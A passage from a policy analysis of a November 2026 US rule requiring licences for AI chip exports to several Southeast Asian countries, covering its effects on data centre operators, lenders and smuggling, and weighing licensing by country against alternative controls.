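**American companies.** No American cloud company's own project in the four countries is publicly known to have been delayed. *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克* (杨, 2026) reports that Oracle provided about 15 percent of DayOne's revenue in the first half of 2026. Under the rule, Oracle can keep buying servers for DayOne's halls without a destination licence, provided that Nvidia allows the shipments. It could also take over space that Chinese tenants give up.

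American ownership does not help much when the customer is Chinese. PaleBlueDot, a neocloud based in Palo Alto, California, is seeking about $600 million for a site in South Korea that would serve the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. South Korea is not on the list for a destination licence either. Lenders are nevertheless asking whether the project needs a licence, and the threshold for rented computing power explains why:

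3 racks × 72 processors × 60,000 TPP = 12.96 million TPP

Three GB300 racks are enough to exceed the limit of 12 million. At the prices Megaspeed's subsidiary paid, they would cost about $10 million, less than 2 percent of what PaleBlueDot wants to raise. The exemption for recommender systems might cover part of the work, since Xiaohongshu has to choose which posts to show its users, but a lender would want written confirmation.

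Zankore, which the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison is developing with Nokia and Nvidia, cannot start without chips, and it needs a destination licence to import them into Indonesia, whoever its customers are. Even Nvidia's direct involvement has not reassured the banks. Faisal reports that the law firm Katten told clients the main risk for lenders lies in a data centre's mix of customers, not its location. That fits PaleBlueDot and Aolani, but Zankore's location is a problem in itself because of the licence requirement.

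**Chinese-linked operators.** DayOne and Bridge have the most to lose in the long run because they depend on ByteDance, though DayOne's existing income looks fairly safe. 杨 reports that most of its contracts run for 10 to 15 years on a take-or-pay basis, so customers owe the money whether or not they use the space. Missed chip deliveries immediately hurt a neocloud that has borrowed to buy the chips, but they hurt a landlord like DayOne only when customers stop ordering new halls.

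In September, DayOne had 962 megawatts in service and 1,328 under construction. ByteDance had reserved 838 megawatts across Malaysia, Thailand and Finland for video and online shopping. Much of that capacity may not be threatened, because the equipment may be ordinary servers or exempt recommender systems. According to the Garcia Herrero analysis, American private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest operators and are considering selling all four. If those companies fell in price, American investors would be hurt even though American cloud companies are exempt.

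*DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reports that DayOne told lenders in late November it was terminating its contracts with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which had rented 18 megawatts. Bridge had already replaced Megaspeed with the cloud provider Zenlayer earlier in the year. These decisions followed the investigation and blacklisting of one company, so they do not show that landlords are dropping Chinese tenants in general. Eighteen megawatts could power about 1,800 H100 servers, or 14,400 chips, excluding the power needed for cooling. Speedmatrix may have installed far fewer, but any chips there will have to be moved, and chips are harder to track during a move than in a running data centre.

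### No clear sign of projects moving

A Malaysian company that built in Manila or Osaka would not need the destination licence, but it would still need the licence for serving a large Chinese tenant. Building in the Gulf would help less, because chips sent to most of the Middle East already need a destination licence.

No project is publicly known to have left the four countries because of the rule. PaleBlueDot was already raising money for a project in South Korea in September, two months before the rule, and ByteDance had reserved space in Finland by then. Garcia Herrero writes that deals in Japan are already under review and that ByteDance's Finnish data centres may fall under the new control, which suggests that the uncertainty has spread to the places where Chinese companies might have gone instead.

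Any move will take time to show. DayOne says it can deliver a data centre in 8.5 to 12 months, which is faster than most developers. At that pace, a replacement site begun on the day the rule took effect would open between August and November 2027 at the earliest. A developer would also have to find land and electricity before starting construction.

There is equally little evidence of a switch to Chinese-made chips. ByteDance was in talks to buy processors for running models from the Shanghai company Iluvatar CoreX, and was considering a similar deal with Baidu, but Outlook Business dates those talks to June. Garcia Herrero expects both supply and performance to be constraints, because AI chip designers compete with makers of phone and car chips for limited capacity at SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. An operator in Johor would also face a legal risk. BIS warned in May 2025 that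 using certain Huawei Ascend processors could itself breach the EAR.

AsiaOne describes neoclouds as "scrambling" to get licences, but no approval or refusal under the new rule is publicly known. BIS normally keeps individual applications confidential, so the first reliable news may come from a company that announces it has drawn its loan.

### Forecasts and early measurements

Bankers disagree about how long the delays will last. The Malaysian executives who spoke before the rule expected up to six months. Singapore loan bankers later predicted that loans for AI processors in Southeast Asia would slow for six to twelve months. Counted from mid-November, the longest delays in those forecasts would end in May and November 2027 respectively. Bankers can see which deals are waiting, so their forecasts are useful, but they don't know how many licences BIS will grant. According to Faisal, analysts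 at the credit rating agency S&P Global wrote on 24 November that lenders would probably stay cautious even if Washington reversed the rule at once, because they had seen how far American policy could reach.

Garcia Herrero suggests several figures to watch. Malaysia's server imports should fall if the halt continues, although deliveries to American companies could hide part of the drop. The rent for an AI processor would rise if new chips stopped arriving and fall if Chinese tenants left. US approvals for Chinese tenants would be the most direct evidence if they were published.

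Investment approvals will probably be slow to reflect the rule's effects. According to Teoh, data centres made up 43.9 percent (95.8 billion ringgit) of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4 percent in 2021. An approval is permission to carry out a plan, and a company with a stalled loan has no reason to give up that permission. Work on buildings already under construction will also continue for a while, since stopping halfway wastes the money already spent. If the rule does lasting damage, empty data halls in 2027 will be better evidence of it than anything visible now.

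### China's response and the trade truce

The US-China trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, before public comment on the rule closes and five weeks before existing services need a licence. Garcia Herrero thinks the outcome depends on talks between the two governments before then. She notes that China still has great leverage through its control of critical minerals, especially rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. No Chinese countermeasure against the November 2026 rule is publicly known. If Beijing restricted rare earth exports again, American manufacturers would have a strong reason to press for a compromise.

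BIS's suspension of the Affiliates Rule is due to end on the same day. If the suspension lapses, landlords and lenders will have to check another set of ownership charts. A deal could instead extend the suspension or relax the chip rule.

Congress may limit how much the administration can offer. If the defence bill becomes law with its licence requirement for remote access, the administration could still decide how readily to grant licences, but it could not simply drop the requirement as part of a deal.

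## Arguments for and against licensing chips by country

The defence bill would put a licence for rented computing power into statute. The separate licence for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil appears to rest on the BIS rule alone, so the administration could still narrow it or drop it. The case for keeping it depends on four claims:

1. These countries carry a higher risk of diversion than others.
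2. A licence requirement lowers that risk.
3. The trade will not simply move to countries without the requirement.
4. The gain outweighs the cost.

### Do the listed countries carry a higher risk?

BIS says the countries it chose pose a higher than normal risk, but its introduction to the rule gives no figures to support the choice and does not define a normal level of risk. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Republican and Democrat on the House China committee, had taken the same view in January 2025, when they asked for strict licensing of chip exports to countries such as Singapore unless those countries cracked down on shipments to China. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute, has also pointed to the surge in orders from Southeast Asia.

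A surge in a country's chip orders is weak evidence of a high smuggling rate, because a country that imports more chips can lose more of them even if a smaller share is smuggled. Suppose one country imports 500,000 advanced AI chips a year and smugglers take 5,000, while another imports 10,000 and loses 1,000. The larger importer loses five times as many chips, and probably has more court cases and news stories about smuggling, but it loses 1 percent of its imports, compared with 10 percent for the smaller one.

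Supporters of the licence can reply that the number of chips matters more than the percentage, since a Chinese developer can train a model on 5,000 chips wherever they came from. That is a fair reason to watch the larger importer closely. But the percentage still affects how much work licensing involves, because BIS would have to process 495,000 lawful chips to catch the 5,000.

Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate a smuggling rate for Southeast Asia. Prosecutors' allegations in the Super Micro case give a rough idea of how many chips smugglers may have taken, but there is no public count of how many arrived in the region. A comparison would also need the same figures for places that BIS left off the list, such as Taiwan and Japan. In the Texas and Florida cases, the chips started out in the United States.

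Some local evidence supports BIS. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's subsidiary there as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that they found unused server racks with no AI processors in them. The chips may have gone elsewhere, or the supplier may never have delivered them. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, has accepted part of the American concern, telling CNBC that Thailand did not want to be a hub for sending these goods on to China and would look more closely at data centres.

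The politics of the rule make BIS's judgement harder to assess. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick repeatedly delayed listing Singapore and went ahead only once his department faced criticism. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), describes the department as "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. The delays suggest that officials had considered listing Singapore before the Megaspeed scandal, so their concern predated November, and that they acted when they did because of political pressure rather than a new measurement of risk.

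It is also unclear who chose the countries, because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule rather than BIS. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. BIS could answer many of these doubts by publishing the results of its past end-use checks for each country.

### What a licence adds to existing law

Reuters describes the licence as an effort to cut illegal diversion. But sending H100s to China without a licence was already a crime, and a smuggler willing to risk 20 years in prison for that will probably also lie on an application to export chips to Malaysia. The new requirement might therefore mainly inconvenience honest applicants.

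Supporters of licensing reply that an application forces the buyer to identify itself before the chips leave the supplier. A front company formed last month might want 100 H100 servers, which would cost about $24 million at the price Megaspeed's subsidiary paid. Before the rule, the company had to satisfy only a server maker that wanted the sale. Now BIS can ask where the money came from and which building will house the machines, and compare the answers with intelligence that no server maker has. It can refuse a license without proving that anyone planned a crime.

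An established operator that expects to buy new chips every year has a strong reason to comply with its licence, because it could lose future orders if BIS finds servers missing. A front company has less to lose because it can close after one shipment, so screening before delivery matters most for new buyers.

Neither effect lasts long without checks after delivery. An operator can pass the screening honestly and sell the servers a year later, or show an inspector replicas, as the conspirators in the Super Micro case allegedly did. BIS already had few officers abroad, and more applications could leave its staff less time for inspections.

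BIS can partly deal with this through the terms of the licence, for example by requiring a Malaysian buyer to report serial numbers regularly and open its data halls to inspectors. Stan notes that American-owned buyers must already file monthly reports to keep their exemption. BIS officers would still need Malaysia's consent to visit, but a company that had accepted inspections as a licence condition would find it harder to object to one.

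A licence with no follow-up lowers the risk from newly created buyers but does much less to prevent later resale. It also does little to stop a buyer from keeping its chips in Johor and renting them to companies in Shenzhen. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy chips. Without the separate control on rented computing power, a strict destination licence could have replaced some smuggling with rental.

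### Will the trade move?

To deal with evasion shifting to countries where no licence is required, the administration relies on the commerce secretary's power to add countries to the requirement and on threats against governments that tolerate evasion. The AI Diffusion Rule instead required a licence for almost every destination. Its replacement requires no destination licence for most of the world, including the Philippines.

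How much this matters depends on how much of the blocked trade finds another route:

net reduction = share of diversion stopped × (1 − share that moves elsewhere)

If licensing stopped 80 percent of diversion through the five countries, but half of the stopped trade moved to other countries, the net reduction would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. These figures are hypothetical, and no one has measured either share. Licensing would still reduce diversion even if much of the trade moved, as long as the new routes carried fewer chips than licensing had stopped.

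Experience since 2023 gives opponents some support. That year's destination licence covered Vietnam but not Singapore or Malaysia, and the largest alleged diversion scheme so far used buyers in Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025. This is consistent with smugglers choosing countries outside the licence. But the region was also building data centres quickly for ordinary commercial reasons, which would have helped smugglers disguise their purchases even if the same rules had applied to every country.

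Supporters can answer objections about Southeast Asia better than the five-country list alone suggests, because chip exports to Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar also need a licence. Only the Philippines, Brunei and Timor-Leste remain outside the requirement. Brunei and Timor-Leste have so few large data centres that an order for 500 servers would look odd, and Philippine law lets officials track a listed item to a new user.

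Smugglers can also set up outside the region within weeks, because a front company needs an address, a bank account and a freight forwarder, but not a data centre. A genuine operator that moved would have to find land and electricity and spend most of a year building, and it would still need a licence to rent to large Chinese tenants.

The claim that licensing by country will not shift trade to other countries is much stronger for data centres than for smuggling. Commerce can require licences for the Philippines after diversion starts there, but smugglers may already have moved to another country. BIS could treat a sudden rise in a small country's server imports as a useful warning if it monitors customs data.

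### Is the gain worth the cost?

The rule's supporters in the administration and Congress argue that computing power in Chinese hands could help China's armed forces and intelligence services. The Institute for Progress has estimated how much computing power Chinese companies smuggle and rent, and it uses those estimates to argue for tighter limits on cloud access. But the case for limiting rental does not necessarily support licensing every local buyer.

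The existing estimates allow a rough comparison. The institute thinks smuggled chips supply about 22 percent of Chinese AI companies' computing power. The chips allegedly diverted in the Super Micro case equal about 2.5 to 12 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate of all smuggling:

0.22 × 0.025 = 0.55 percent

0.22 × 0.12 = 2.6 percent

Stopping diversion on that scale would remove between 0.5 and 3 percent of Chinese companies' computing power. Rental from Southeast Asia may supply about 15 percent, and the control on rented computing power already covers the larger deals. These estimates are for different years, and undetected smuggling could make the gain from stopping diversion several times larger. But on present evidence, the destination licence is the less valuable half of the rule.

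US policy on direct sales to China also reduces the benefit of licensing chips by country. BIS now considers applications to ship H200s to China case by case. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that this policy gives China high-end chips it could not otherwise get and makes enforcement more ambiguous. Approving 82,000 H200s for Chinese buyers would let in about as many chips as the highest estimate for the Super Micro scheme. Officials can answer that they know who receives a licensed chip and can attach conditions to the sale, while a smuggled chip may go to anyone, including the Chinese military.

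Licensing burdens lawful buyers in the five countries first. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, expects "a two-tier operating environment" in Singapore, where local and other non-American operators face strict licensing while Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. A customer that needs computing power next month may choose an American cloud company simply because its servers are likely to arrive.

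The difference has a security rationale, since US authorities can subpoena an American company's records and fine it without another government's help. But a company's nationality is only a rough guide to whether it can be trusted. US prosecutors have charged people at American companies with smuggling, including a co-founder of Super Micro. Meanwhile, a Japanese operator with a clean record still needs a licence for chips sent to Singapore. BIS could keep the security benefit and treat buyers more evenly by exempting any company that accepts the same reports and inspections.

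Local banks also bear part of the cost. Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion of syndicated loans to data centres in Southeast Asia since 2023 and estimates that the region's own banks supplied 31 percent, or about $15 billion. European banks supplied 19 percent and Chinese banks 12 percent. She finds only $3.6 billion of loans to projects that earn more than 80 percent of their revenue from China-linked customers, though she warns that the data are scarce. On those figures, many of the lenders now facing licence delays finance projects that do not depend heavily on China.

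### What companies and regional analysts say

Nvidia has no publicly known position on the five-country licence. In January 2025 it called the AI Diffusion Rule "unprecedented and misguided", and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long opposed broad limits on sales. According to The National, Huang has argued that selling chips in China would help keep the country dependent on American technology. The same reasoning would favour easy sales to Malaysia. Nvidia earns money from those sales, so the argument should be checked, though it may still be right.

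For now the company has been more cautious than its lobbying might suggest. It halted server shipments to all four Southeast Asian countries, which it would have had less reason to do if it thought the rule harmless to its lawful customers.

The Semiconductor Industry Association also opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, warning that it would hand important markets to foreign competitors. Its opposition is evidence of how the industry sees licensing by country, although the 2025 rule was much broader than the present one. Data centre companies have been more guarded. Serene Nah, Asia-Pacific head of the American company Digital Realty, stressed to reporters that "it's still an interim rule", Ang reports. Digital Realty's own purchases should qualify for the American exemption, but many customers who bring servers into its buildings may not.

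Much of the commentary in Southeast Asia concerns the region's position between the United States and China. Steven Okun and Noemie Viterale of the consultancy APAC Advisors write in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* (2026) that companies in Singapore and Malaysia have tried to belong to both US and Chinese technology networks, and that this is increasingly difficult. *The US-China AI chip war*, an opinion article in Eco-Business, separates the choice of a technology supplier from the task of preventing illegal diversion, so a government could take smuggling seriously and still refuse to choose a side.

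Experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (2026) warn of damage to the region's reputation and AI plans, but also see a chance to toughen oversight. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, has said that about 6,000 American companies operate there, according to Stan. Some of those companies buy computing power from local operators, so a licence requirement aimed at local buyers can also affect American customers.

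### Would buyers turn to Chinese hardware?

BIS says it wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate purposes, but Garekar sees a tension between that aim and the new licence. If an Indonesian company waits months for permission to buy H100s, a Chinese supplier may offer it Huawei processors instead, and software written for those processors could tie the company to Chinese equipment for years.

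At present the alternative is poor. Garcia Herrero's comparison has two leading Chinese processors performing 55 to 75 percent below the H100, so each delivers between 45 and 25 percent of its speed. Matching 1,000 H100s would take:

1,000 ÷ 0.45 = about 2,200 of the better chips

1,000 ÷ 0.25 = 4,000 of the slower ones

A buyer of Chinese chips would also need more space and more network equipment to connect them, and China's manufacturers are struggling to supply their own market. Chinese sellers therefore cannot take much of Southeast Asia's business soon. The objection is more serious over five or ten years, because a government that has seen Washington change the rules several times since 2022 may want a second supplier, even one with worse chips.

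A quick, predictable licence would do less harm than a slow one. Without a clear review policy for ordinary buyers in the five countries, an operator cannot tell its bank whether a licence is likely or how long it will take.

### The main alternatives

Washington could base licensing decisions more on who the customer is. The ultimate-parent test already does this for Chinese-owned buyers. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reports that Beijing criticised BIS's May guidance on the test, while lawyers saw the guidance mostly as a clarification. BIS can also list individual companies. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* reports that BIS put 140 companies, including some from Singapore, on the Entity List in December 2024 over diversion risk.

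Licensing based on the customer rather than the country covers a suspect buyer wherever it operates, without restricting legitimate buyers such as a Malaysian bank. It is weak against front companies that conceal their ownership. It works best when sellers and cloud operators have to check who their customers are, and the Institute for Security and Technology expects the Remote Access Security Act to require more of these checks. The bill has support in both parties. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as backers of the Senate version.

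BIS could also approve particular data centres. Its Validated End-User programme lets a designated company receive specified goods without its suppliers applying for a licence each time (Holland & Knight, 2024). BIS opened the programme to data centres in 2024. Eligibility depends on the destination and the goods, and BIS can withdraw the status, as it did for three entities in China in December 2024. For a Johor operator, approval would replace repeated applications with one thorough examination, and the operator could still lose that approval after the chips arrived.

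Approving individual operators would suit Singapore's request for trusted access, but it cannot fully replace licensing by country, because an operator has little reason to seek approval if it can buy the same chips without it. Large companies can also afford the lawyers, security systems and audits needed for approval more easily than a new Indonesian cloud company can.

Location verification does not require ranking countries. If a chip meant for Johor reports its location as Shenzhen, that is evidence of diversion regardless of where the buyer is from, and honest operators need to do little more than run the software. However, location verification cannot identify who is renting the chip, and it works only on chips that have the necessary technology.

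Governments in the region could instead adopt similar laws, with a common definition of an AI server and export permits that customs officers can check against import records. The US has rewarded this before, according to CSIS, with exemptions in the December 2024 rules for countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted controls aligned with American policy. Those countries are close US allies with established control systems, while Indonesia has no general strategic trade law, so a regional agreement would take much longer. Smugglers could also route chips through any country that stayed out.

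| Approach | Depends on country risk? | Effect on diversion | Can the trade avoid it by moving? | Who bears most of the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing by country | Yes | Screens buyers before delivery; needs later checks | Yes, to unlisted countries | Non-American buyers in listed countries |
| Licensing by customer | No | Strong against open Chinese ownership, weak against front companies | No | Sellers and cloud operators |
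| Approved data centres | Partly | Strong if BIS keeps inspecting | Yes, unless other sites need a licence | Applicants, especially small ones |
| Location verification | No | Detects moved chips but not prohibited tenants | No, if the chip carries it | Chipmakers and operators |
| Harmonised regional law | No | Lets local police act against re-export | Yes, to countries that do not join | Host governments and exporters |

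Combining the first four options would be more practical than choosing one. BIS could keep the country licence for new and unknown buyers and exempt operators of any nationality that identify their tenants, run location software and accept surprise inspections. That would reduce the advantage of American ownership while keeping the main benefit of screening. BIS would still have to decide how much evidence of good conduct is enough, and it may not have the inspectors it would need.

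### Facts and the right to choose customers

Better data would narrow several of these disagreements. Import and inspection records could show whether Malaysia loses a larger share of its chips than Japan does. A year of licensing would show how long applications take, and customs figures might reveal a new route through Manila. Data could also show whether local buyers switch to Huawei, although that may take years.

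Data on chip smuggling cannot settle whether Malaysia may let its data centres serve Chinese companies. Even if an audit accounted for every advanced chip in Johor, Moolenaar could object to Alibaba training a model on them, because his concern is China's access to the computing power. If the audit found thousands of chips missing, Prime Minister Anwar could promise to prosecute the smugglers and still refuse to exclude lawful Chinese tenants.

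The United States and Malaysia each have a serious claim to control how the chips are used. The United States argues that it may set conditions on the use of American companies' technology, and that buyers who dislike the conditions can buy something else. Malaysia can answer that it decides which business is lawful on its own territory, especially when both the landlord and the cloud operator are Malaysian. The American claim is easier to defend for a chip that a buyer orders today, knowing the terms, than for one bought lawfully two years ago.

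The governments are closer to agreement on smuggling. Kirida does not want Thailand to become a transhipment hub, and Teo promises to investigate companies that break Singapore's laws while violating another country's. Both could help BIS find missing servers without accepting that Washington may choose their data centres' tenants. The November 2026 rule makes such cooperation harder to separate from the dispute over tenants, because a Malaysian operator may have to state in the same licence application where its chips will be and which Chinese companies will use them.
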